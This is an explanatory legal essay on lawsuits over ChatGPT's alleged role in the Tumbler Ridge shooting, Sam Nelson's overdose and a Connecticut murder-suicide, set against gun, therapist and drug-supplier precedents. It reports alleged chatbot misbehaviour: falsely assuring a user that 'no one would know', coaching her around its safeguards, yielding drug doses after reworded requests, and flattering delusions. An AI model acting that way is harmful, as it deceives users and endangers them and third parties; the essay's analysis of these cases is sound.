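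OpenAI accepts that it banned her and did not report her, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for the failure to report. Accounts differ on how the company made that decision. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, made the decision and that the company was protecting its reputation. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that staff debated calling the police and decided against it. The difference matters because leaders who overrule their experts are easier to blame than experts who disagreed and got it wrong.

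What the staff had read also matters. In December a judge unsealed much of the complaints, and *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the conversations in them. In spring 2025 the shooter allegedly told ChatGPT that she enjoyed thinking about a mass-casualty attack but hadn't acted on the thought. In other exchanges she said she had access to guns, and discussed attacking a shopping mall in Edmonton and a high-rise in Calgary. ChatGPT allegedly told her that she was no longer just thinking about violence but arming herself, and that it was not going to call the police.

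These excerpts are damning, but the plaintiffs chose them, and OpenAI's staff can't have seen all of them in June, because one exchange, about whether people would idolise her as a female shooter, took place after the ban, about six months before the attack. The targets reported so far are a long way from Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI knew she was planning this particular attack therefore goes further than the published evidence, though it is easier to believe that OpenAI knew she might attack someone somewhere.

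### The suits and OpenAI's answer

Seven families sued OpenAI in a California federal court in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's design is dangerous and that the company chose not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). In September, another 30 people who had been at the school, including teachers and students, brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the new suits came about because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, which also alleges that leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

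Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI on 17 November for $2.035 billion. His office's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), accuses the company of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state blames the Tumbler Ridge shooting partly on missing age checks and parental controls. Rayfield told OPB that no particular incident in Oregon had prompted the suit (*Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). Because he is suing under a consumer-protection law, the state mainly has to show that OpenAI misled people about its product, and it may not need to prove what caused the deaths in Canada.

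OpenAI first responded to the Tumbler Ridge suits by arguing that they belong in British Columbia, because the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument is about where to hold a trial, but it also suggests who else might have prevented the attack. This is awkward for the province, which is suing over a failure to prevent the shooting but is itself responsible for much of what OpenAI lists.

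In a second motion, which became public on 7 December, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to tell the police. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI can reasonably cite those numbers against the charge that ChatGPT was a willing accomplice, but they do little to answer the charge that the company should have told the police, because that many refusals gave it a lot of warning.

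### A dealer who knows the buyer

In the Florida case, OpenAI's defenders could compare the company to a gun maker that doesn't know which buyer will kill. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's position after the June review was closer to that of a gun dealer who knows that one customer is dangerous. The law on negligent entrustment, which covers supplying a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, treats the two very differently.

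In June 2012 a Missouri woman, Janet Delana, phoned a gun shop and begged the staff not to sell her daughter another gun, because the daughter was severely mentally ill. Two days later the shop sold her one, and she shot her father dead with it the same day. Missouri's highest court ruled in 2016 that Delana could sue for negligent entrustment despite the federal Act of 2005. The shop settled for $2.2 million. It would have had a good excuse if the daughter had been a stranger who passed the background check, but Delana had warned the staff about her.

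OpenAI stopped serving the customer, which the Missouri shop failed to do, but she came back with a second account. If a gun dealer turns a woman away and she returns in disguise, we want to know how good the disguise was. Here, we need to know what OpenAI could see that linked the second account to the first. The comparison with the Missouri shop is close if OpenAI recognised her and kept serving her, but if she hid the connection well, OpenAI is more like a dealer who was fooled.

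The comparison is also weaker because Delana's daughter killed her father with the gun the shop sold her, whereas the Tumbler Ridge shooter did not kill anyone with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths. Mother Jones magazine reported this autumn that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting round its own safeguards and on improving a weapon accessory she had made, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI replies that after a run of safety messages in autumn 2025, she complained about the newer version and said she would use another AI model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If so, most of whatever she learned from ChatGPT probably came well before the attack.

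Even if the comparison with a dealer fit perfectly, it would cover only half of the complaint. The law of entrustment requires a dealer to refuse to sell to a dangerous customer, but not to call the police. To blame OpenAI for not alerting the police, the plaintiffs need to compare it with someone who was required to report a danger.

### A therapist who hears a threat

The obvious comparison is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from abroad. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, decided that he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

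California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to that person. This might mean warning the person or telling the police. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

Like the therapist, a chatbot company receives threats that nobody else hears and could pass them on. OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty. In Kitson (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, the law professor Bryan Choi says that under current law a chatbot does not have the special relationship with its user that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma, also a law professor, points out that therapists are licensed professionals trained in assessing threats, while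 AI companies have neither the expertise nor the accountability.

Sharma's point is a strong reason not to blame a company for failing to recognise a danger that a trained therapist would have spotted. It has less force if, as the plaintiffs allege, a team whose job was to assess such conversations did recognise the danger and wanted to call the police. The complaint is then that OpenAI ignored that team's good judgement.

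A more serious difficulty for the plaintiffs is that the threat in *Tarasoff* was against a particular person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court that had decided *Tarasoff* found that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because there was no identifiable victim and general warnings would do little good. California later wrote a similar limit into its statute on therapists. OpenAI relies on this limit when it argues in its motion that a therapist's duty concerns threats against "a readily identifiable person". Someone reading about a mall in Edmonton would not have known to warn the students of Tumbler Ridge.

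But we should ask what the limit is for, as the judges did with the ginger beer and the lift. It makes sense if the remedy is to warn the victim, because you can't warn somebody you can't identify, but less sense if the remedy is to tell the police, who can visit the person making the threats whoever she means to hurt. In *Smith v. Jones*, a 1999 case from British Columbia, the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal a man's plan to kill sex workers in one district of Vancouver. The man had not chosen a victim, but a threat to an identifiable group was enough. The ruling allowed the psychiatrist to speak but did not require him to, so it would only partly help the plaintiffs if OpenAI succeeds in moving the suits to Canada.

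### Everyone else who did nothing

The plaintiffs need a duty because silence is an omission, and it is hard to say which omissions count as causes. Suppose a gardener promises to water your plants while you are away, forgets, and the plants die. They would have lived if he had watered them, so his failure was a but-for cause of their death. But they would also have lived if the King of England had watered them, so by the same test his failure was a cause too. The philosopher Sarah McGrath describes this as a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, in which case the gardener didn't cause the plants' death, or there are vastly more causes than anybody believes.

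The usual solution is to count an omission as a cause only if the person was supposed to act. The gardener's omission then counts and the King's doesn't, because only the gardener had promised to act. This fits the experiments on the professor who took the pen, in which people named whoever had broken a rule as the cause.

If that is right, we have to decide what OpenAI was supposed to do before we can call an omission like its silence a cause. With guns, we can establish that a killer needed his gun without first deciding what its maker owed anybody. People who say "OpenAI's silence caused these deaths" and conclude that it must have had a duty to speak are therefore arguing in a circle, because without that duty its silence is no more a cause than the silence of a stranger who knew nothing.

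Someone can be "supposed to" report a threat without being legally required to. Most people think that a person who learns of a serious threat to kill, and can report it without much sacrifice, ought to do so, whether or not a court could make him pay damages for keeping quiet. Altman's apology is consistent with OpenAI's motion if he accepts a moral duty of this kind while the company's lawyers deny a legal one.

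The plaintiffs might also argue that OpenAI took on a legal duty by setting up a team to review dangerous accounts. Under American law, people who volunteer to protect others sometimes have a duty to do it carefully, typically when others relied on them or when doing it badly made things worse. But the people of Tumbler Ridge had presumably never heard of the team, and banning the shooter seems unlikely to have made her more dangerous than leaving her account open.

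### What the police would have done

If OpenAI did have a duty, the but-for question is what would have happened if it had called the police in June 2025. *Tarasoff* is a discouraging precedent, because the psychologist did tell the police, and they let Poddar go.

Canadian police can ask a court for a warrant to seize guns from someone whose possession of them endangers others, and in British Columbia they can take a person to a doctor if she appears to be mentally ill and likely to hurt somebody. It is uncertain whether officers would have done either on the strength of the chat logs. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the police would have had far longer to act than in Florida, but the shooter would also have had plenty of time to get another gun. It would help to know what the police already knew about her and how they had handled similar tips.

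In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiffs have to show that a report would more likely than not have prevented the deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 30% chance of doing so. The plaintiffs would lose on that point. Yet a 30% chance of saving eight people amounts to 2.4 lives saved on average, and it would be very wrong to pass that up to avoid making a phone call. So OpenAI could deserve a lot of blame even if it owed no damages.

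If the police would certainly have ignored the report, OpenAI and the police would be like Sartorio's two workers, neither of whom could use the other as an excuse.

### How many harmless people would a rule catch?

OpenAI's strongest defence is probably that it had to set a policy for everyone who writes alarming things, most of whom are harmless, rather than decide about one shooter. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, tells Kitson that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one.

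In the Florida example, the invented company's filter flags 45 of the 50 users planning a mass shooting, along with 50,000 harmless people. The table compares three rules for what the company does next, and all its numbers are made up.

| Rule | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everyone the filter flags | 45 | 50,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
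| Report those whom a human reviewer finds credible | 40 | 1,000 | 1 in 26 |
| Report only threats against an identifiable person | 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 |

The third rule is roughly the one for therapists in California. It is right most often, but it misses 40 of the 50 dangerous people and would probably have missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Moving from the third rule to the second catches 30 more dangerous people and reports 950 more harmless ones, or about 32 for each extra person caught. Moving from the second to the first catches only 5 more and reports another 9,800 harmless people for each of them. With these numbers, the first rule is absurd, but the second looks defensible if a police visit does an innocent person only modest harm.

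It sometimes does much more than that, particularly when the innocent person is a frightened teenager. Sharma also warns that monitoring tools could wrongly flag minority groups more often because of biases in their training data.

The false-alarm argument is therefore a reason against reporting everybody, but if the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's human reviewers had already picked out this account to report to the police, which puts it in the second row. OpenAI can still reply that even in that row 25 of every 26 reports are mistaken, and that we hear only about the other one. It would help to know how many other accounts its staff wanted to report that year, and what became of those users.

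### Privacy, and users who go elsewhere

Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer, argues in Kitson's article that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. This is a serious objection to a law that makes companies read their users' conversations, but it has less bearing on the decision in June 2025, when OpenAI had already read the conversations. Identifying threats accurately also conflicts with protecting privacy. Barez thinks the way to identify a credible threat is to look for patterns across many sessions, which means reading more.

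Reporting users to the police may also discourage people from confiding thoughts that they will never act on, and they would then never see the chatbot's advice to get help. Dangerous users may leave for another chatbot. The Tumbler Ridge shooter said she would switch to another AI model merely because ChatGPT had become more cautious. If only one company reports threats, people with something to hide can use its competitors, and even a rule for the whole industry would not cover models that people run on their own computers. But the objection that users will leave is also weaker in this case, because she left in the autumn and a report in June would have reached the police before then.

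Therapists face the same problem, and they deal with it partly by telling patients at the start when they would break confidentiality. But ChatGPT allegedly wrote to the shooter, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." This was untrue, since OpenAI's software was scanning conversations and its staff could read them.

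## Drug dealers and drug makers in court

Comparing OpenAI to a drug dealer is a weaker accusation than it sounds, because someone who dies of an overdose has usually chosen freely to take the drug, whereas the people shot in Tallahassee and Tumbler Ridge had no say in the risk that killed them. The comparison is also vague, because courts have treated street dealers, companies that play down how addictive their painkillers are, and makers of tested and labelled medicines quite differently.

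### The dealer and the informed customer

In 1996 Marco Bosque asked Simon Kennedy, who lived in the same English hostel, for something to make him sleep. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a case note in the Journal of Criminal Law, Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. Bosque injected himself, handed back the syringe and soon afterwards stopped breathing. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter.

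In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords considered when a court may convict a drug supplier of manslaughter if the user freely takes the drug himself and dies. Its answer, quoted in a later appeal judgment published by The National Archives, was "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction.

The prosecution had relied on an old offence that covers anyone who administers a poison or causes somebody to take it. NZ Criminal Law (2007), a legal blog, reports that the prosecution accepted it could not argue that Kennedy caused Bosque to take the heroin, because Bosque's decision was voluntary and informed. That left only the claim that Kennedy had administered the heroin, and the Lords thought Bosque had done that himself. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying heroin, which is a serious crime whether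 or not anybody dies.

The Lords limited this rule to a "fully informed and responsible adult". They said that the law makes exceptions for the young, for people who aren't fully responsible for their actions, and for those who act under duress, deception or a mistake. Even when the user makes an informed choice, the supplier can still be liable for what they do afterwards. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of Gemma Evans, who had given heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister, seen that she was in a bad way and failed to call for help. Evans had helped to create the danger, so she had a duty to act once she knew or should have known that it threatened her sister's life.

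### Which drug killed him?

Under American federal law, an ordinary heroin dealer faces up to 20 years in prison, but at least 20 years if a death "results from the use" of what he sold.

In April 2010 Joshua Banka bought heroin from Marcus Burrage and died the next morning after a long drug binge. According to *Marcus Andrew Burrage, Petitioner v. United States* (Scalia, 2014), Banka had also taken oxycodone and two sedatives. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death, but neither could say whether he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that the heroin only had to be a "contributing cause" of the death, and Burrage was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

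The Supreme Court ruled that the heroin had to be a but-for cause of the death, not just a contributing one. Scalia explained this with baseball. If the first batter hits a home run and his team wins 1–0, the win resulted from the home run, even though it also needed good pitching. If the team wins 5–2, nobody would say the win resulted from that home run. The government objected that this rule lets dealers benefit from customers mixing drugs, since at least 46% of fatal overdoses in 2010 involved more than one. Scalia replied that the government couldn't say how large a contribution had to be before it counted.

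An invented overdose shows how the two rulings differ. Suppose a man stops breathing when the drugs in his body reach a combined effect of 10 units. (Real drugs don't add up this neatly.) He buys heroin with an effect of 4 and takes it on top of pills and alcohol he already had.

| What the man believes he bought | Heroin | Pills and alcohol | Would he have lived without the heroin? | *Burrage*: did the death result from it? | *Kennedy*: could it be manslaughter? |
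|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heroin | 4 | 12 | No | No | No |
| A mild herbal remedy, because the dealer lied | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

*Burrage* depends on the first of the seven questions, whether the harm would have happened anyway, regardless of what the user knew. *Kennedy* depends on the second, whether a free and informed act came between the dealer's act and the death. If the user made such a choice, the dealer is not guilty, even if the user would have lived without the drug. The American statute doesn't allow that defence because it covers deaths that result from the *use* of a drug, and somebody generally has to choose to use it.

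The two rulings don't contradict each other, because they are about different crimes and the Supreme Court left open whether Banka's death also had to be foreseeable. Justia Verdict's *Burrage v. United States and the Role of Harm Causation in Culpability* (2014) notes that a dealer might still face the longer sentence if his drug alone would have killed the user, even if other drugs would have too.

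In the first two rows of the table, the dealer does exactly the same thing, but his extra punishment depends on what else his customer took. That is a problem for anyone who wants the sentence to match the blame. The standard of proof matters too. One of the experts said that Banka's death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin. That leaves room for reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, but it might satisfy a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not.

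### The company that played down the danger

Purdue Pharma began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and its sales staff told doctors that the risk of addiction was low. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug with intent to mislead.

A company that does this loses most of Kennedy's excuse. Patients told that a drug is hardly addictive are not fully informed when they start taking it, and once addicted, they are not entirely free when they keep taking it. Their doctors, who might have protected them, had heard the same sales pitch.

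Courts have still disagreed about whether such companies must pay for the results. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson, another opioid maker, to pay about $465 million because he found that its misleading marketing had created a public nuisance. Chicago had tried the same theory against gun makers. In November 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed the judgment five to one. It reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a right belonging to the whole public, that a manufacturer usually can't control a product after selling it, and that the theory could leave a company liable forever. The court thought a complaint about missing warnings belonged in product liability law, and it did not rule that the marketing was honest.

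OpenAI could cite this ruling to oppose the public-nuisance claim in Florida's civil suit, though a Florida court need not follow it. But the argument about control would be hard for OpenAI to use, because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

Outside Oklahoma, Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to pay state and local governments up to $26 billion in a settlement that took effect in 2022, without admitting wrongdoing. Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, later agreed to a plan worth about $7.4 billion, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025. Most of the money opioid companies have paid has come through settlements, which, like Remington's with the Sandy Hook families, don't establish fault, so Purdue's guilty plea is much better evidence of blame than the size of any company's payment.

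### Tested, labelled and prescribed

The third source case, the maker of a useful but risky medicine, is the one an AI company would choose. Most medicines harm somebody, and American law doesn't treat every side effect as a defect. The standard example is the early rabies vaccine, which sometimes did serious damage but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. A maker that prepares such a drug properly and warns of its dangers is generally not liable for harm that no change in design could have prevented.

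A drug maker normally warns the doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary", and the doctor weighs the risks for each patient. So there are three safeguards between the company and the person harmed: trials before sale, a label, and a doctor who knows the patient.

A drug maker can be held liable even when all three are present. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The federal drug regulator had approved the label, which warned of gangrene, and the clinician had given more than the label recommended. A Vermont jury still held the manufacturer, Wyeth, liable for an inadequate warning and rejected its argument that the clinician's mistakes had broken the chain of causation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

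Helping many people and hurting a few is only part of what excuses a drug maker. A chatbot company that makes the same defense also has to show that it tested the chatbot properly, warned users in a way they would notice, and could not have made it safer without making it much less useful. Unlike prescription drugs, chatbots also usually reach users without a doctor's involvement.

### Sam Nelson's questions

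The main drug case against an AI company concerns a chatbot that gave advice about drugs. Sam Nelson, a Californian psychology student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 at 19. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) draws on 18 months of chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the newspaper. In November 2023 he asked ChatGPT about kratom, saying he wanted to be sure he didn't overdose. When it refused to help, he replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

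Nelson kept asking about drugs, sometimes rewording a question after ChatGPT refused to answer, and it began to advise him on doses and combinations. Shortly after midnight on the day he died, he told it that he had taken kratom, which Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) describes as "an herbal product with opioid-like effects". He asked whether Xanax, a sedative, would ease his nausea. According to SFGATE, ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said he should take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants such as alcohol, but it also recommended a dose. Nelson had been drinking, and he died from the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist who reviewed the exchange for SFGATE, said he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to somebody using kratom.

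Turner-Scott and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 12 May 2026. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) lists nine claims, including defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine. The parents allege that ChatGPT still refused their son's drug questions in April 2024 but stopped refusing when OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, the next month. They say Altman cut months of planned safety testing to about a week to launch before Google, and that OpenAI instructed the model to "inform – not influence" on subjects such as drugs. They also say ChatGPT stored the fact that their son had a severe substance problem and used it to personalise its advice.

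OpenAI called the death "heartbreaking" and said that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Its statement in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* added that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" and that today's safeguards identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide users to real-world help. Ticong's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that after the parents sued, the company announced it was training ChatGPT to notice risks that build up over time. Replacing the model is a good response to the worry that such a death will happen again, but it is irrelevant to whether the old model was safe enough in May 2025.

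The parents' side has overstated its case in at least one respect. Their lawyer, Matthew Bergman, says in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". That seems inconsistent with the logs SFGATE describes and with the complaint itself. PPC Land quotes the complaint as alleging that, earlier in the same conversation, ChatGPT described mixing sedatives as "how people stop breathing". The complaint's version is arguably worse for OpenAI, because in it ChatGPT gave the relevant warning and then recommended the drug anyway.

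### An adviser with no drugs to sell

Nelson's parents call ChatGPT an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*. They don't liken it to a drug, whereas the suits over delusions compare chatbots with a drug that triggers mental illness. The table compares the parents' allegations with the three drug cases.

| Question | Street dealer | Promoter of an addictive drug | Maker of an approved medicine | OpenAI in the Nelson suit |
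|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would the harm have happened anyway? | Often unclear if there were several drugs | Hard to tell for any one patient | Sometimes, from the illness | In dispute |
| 2. Did a free and informed act come between? | Yes, if an adult knew what he was taking | Only partly | Yes, the doctor's and usually the patient's | He chose to take drugs, but perhaps on bad advice |
| 3. What did the company or dealer know? | That some customers die | That patients were becoming addicted | The side effects found in trials | ChatGPT had allegedly stored his drug problem |
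| 4. Was the help general or fitted to a plan? | General | General | General, until a doctor fits it to the patient | Fitted to his drugs and symptoms |
| 5. Was there control afterwards? | Almost none | Over its marketing | It can change the label or withdraw the drug | It could refuse, warn or end the conversation |
| 6. Did it change the user's judgement or will? | The drug does | Yes, through addiction | Some medicines do | The parents allege flattery and false reassurance |
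| 7. Did it fail, or work as designed? | It worked | The drug worked but the claims were false | It worked, with a known risk | In dispute |

On the second question, an adviser can't so easily use the dealer's excuse that the user made an informed choice. Kennedy could rely on what Bosque knew about heroin because nobody was relying on Kennedy to explain it. Nelson, however, was asking ChatGPT what was safe. If the answer was wrong, it left him less than fully informed, and it would be strange to let the adviser use his choice as an excuse. Turner-Scott accepts that taking drugs was her son's choice, SFGATE reports, but says ChatGPT gave him a false sense of security.

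OpenAI's best reply is probably that Nelson knew quite a lot. ChatGPT had told him that the mixture was dangerous and that alcohol ruled it out, and he, unlike ChatGPT, knew that he had been drinking. This is a serious point, but an adviser who knows he is talking late at night to somebody with a drug problem might be expected to ask whether that person has been drinking. Mentioning alcohol within a recommendation is a poor substitute for asking about it, particularly when the reader may be drunk.

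The closest human comparison is probably a pharmacist, whose job includes warning people about combinations of drugs. American courts once required little more of pharmacists than filling prescriptions correctly, but some have since gone further. An Indiana court ruled in 1994 that a pharmacist may have to stop refilling a prescription when a customer uses up a dangerous drug much too fast. In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy had a duty to warn a customer when it knew about her allergies and knew that her prescription was unsafe for people with them. In a Massachusetts case, a pharmacy had to pay because it had chosen to give a customer a list of side effects that left out a serious one, and he could reasonably assume that the list was complete.

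These rulings fit the parents' claims about stored information, escalating use and half-warnings closely but not perfectly. A pharmacist is licensed, hands over the drug and sees the customer, whereas ChatGPT supplied nothing and had to rely on what Nelson typed. The lack of a licence helps each side a little. OpenAI can argue that nobody should have expected a professional's care, and the parents can argue that an unlicensed adviser should not have recommended a dose. In a second suit, filed in October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy*). No court has yet tested these claims.

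Turner-Scott also says, in Tech Justice Law's statement, that if ChatGPT had been a person, "it would be behind bars today". Uthmeier made the same argument in Florida. Kennedy's case is a problem for it, because he was a person who handed over the heroin itself, and the Lords still cleared him of manslaughter. A better example for her would be Michael Jackson's doctor, Conrad Murray. A California jury convicted him of involuntary manslaughter in 2011, although his lawyers argued that the singer had given himself the fatal dose. But Murray had supplied a powerful anaesthetic and was supposed to be watching his patient. A friend who gave bad advice by text message would be much less likely to go to prison.

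### Two links to prove

Causation is harder to prove against an adviser than against a dealer. The prosecutors in Burrage had to show that Banka would have lived without the heroin. Nelson's parents have to show both that their son would have lived without the Xanax and that he would not have taken it without ChatGPT's answer.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a jury thinks there is a 70% chance that he would have survived without the Xanax and a 70% chance that he took it because of ChatGPT. Each is more likely than not, but if they are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49%. A jury that considers the two questions one at a time could still find for the parents. The evidence on whether he took the Xanax because of ChatGPT is mixed. SFGATE reports that he had apparently mixed the same two drugs two weeks earlier and survived, so he may not have needed encouragement to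 do it again. But ChatGPT had suggested Xanax for nausea in that earlier conversation too, so the habit may have come from ChatGPT.

The parents also complain that ChatGPT failed to act once their son was in danger, which resembles the case against Gemma Evans. According to PPC Land, they say it never recommended medical attention as his symptoms, including blurred vision, worsened. SFGATE places a question about blurred vision in the earlier conversation, the one he survived. That exchange would still be evidence that ChatGPT tended to reassure him when it should not have, but it could not show that ChatGPT failed to respond to signs of the fatal overdose, so the comparison with Evans depends on what he typed in his last hours.

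A California statute in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that the advice made no difference, or that Nelson was partly at fault.

### What should the chatbot have said?

A court has to compare ChatGPT with something better to decide whether it was defective. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the law professor Robin Feldman says courts will weigh an alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product. Nelson's parents want OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about illicit drugs and automatically end conversations in a medical crisis. They also want OpenAI to suspend its health service until independent experts certify it.

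A blanket refusal might have saved Nelson, but people who want to take drugs will often take them anyway, and may get their information from a forum or a friend who knows less. When Nelson asked about kratom in November 2023, for example, he said he wanted to avoid an overdose, got no information about how dangerous kratom was, and left. Public health workers use the term "harm reduction" for giving drug users accurate warnings without insisting that they quit first, and there is good evidence that some harm reduction programmes save lives.

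That is an argument for talking to drug users about danger, but it does little to defend what ChatGPT allegedly told Nelson. A chatbot could have refused to suggest a dose, explained that nausea after taking a depressant can be a warning sign, asked what else he had taken and told him to call a poison control line. An answer like that would keep most of the benefit of a chatbot that discusses drugs. ChatGPT had given a similar answer two weeks earlier, when a friend typed on Nelson's behalf that he had taken a huge amount of Xanax. It replied that this was a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, as SFGATE describes it, the warnings weakened. Nelson asked it not to go into the dangers because he didn't want to worry, and it told him that what he was feeling was normal.

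## Delusions and chatbots: the drug that triggers an illness

Sam Nelson's parents blame ChatGPT for its advice about drugs. In several other suits, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT itself acted much like a drug, because long conversations with it made people delusional or made delusional people worse. If they are right, OpenAI can't as easily use the defence that has worked best for gun makers and heroin dealers, which is that somebody else made a free and informed choice.

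### Suzanne Adams and her son

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours over several months and posted videos of the conversations on YouTube. The videos show ChatGPT telling him that he isn't mentally ill, that people are conspiring against him and that he has a divine purpose, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

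Both estates are suing OpenAI. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, the bank alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg the printer in his mother's home office was a surveillance device after it blinked. The bank also alleges that when he said his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT treated this as part of an assassination plot.

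Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's own estate, sued in federal court later that month. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a statement from her lawyers at Hagens Berman, says that Soelberg once asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation and that it put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero".

Neither estate claims that ChatGPT made a healthy man ill. Lyons says that Soelberg's mental health "took a turn for the worse" in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT existed, and that he was drinking unsafely. She says ChatGPT at first confirmed his suspicions and soon began suggesting new ones.

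Her lawyers also say that ChatGPT "encouraged and convinced a man to murder his mother", which goes beyond the published evidence. Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific conversation about the man killing his mother or himself. The full chat history might support either side, but the bank says OpenAI has refused to hand it over. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was training ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm such conversations down, but it did not respond to the allegations.

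In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because it largely overlapped with the bank's suit in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a federal court may defer to a parallel state case only in "exceptional" circumstances. Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, whether it caused either death, or whether OpenAI must pay anybody.

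His reasoning is still useful. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him pointing out that ChatGPT might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death but not the son's suicide, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about one of those risks and not the other.

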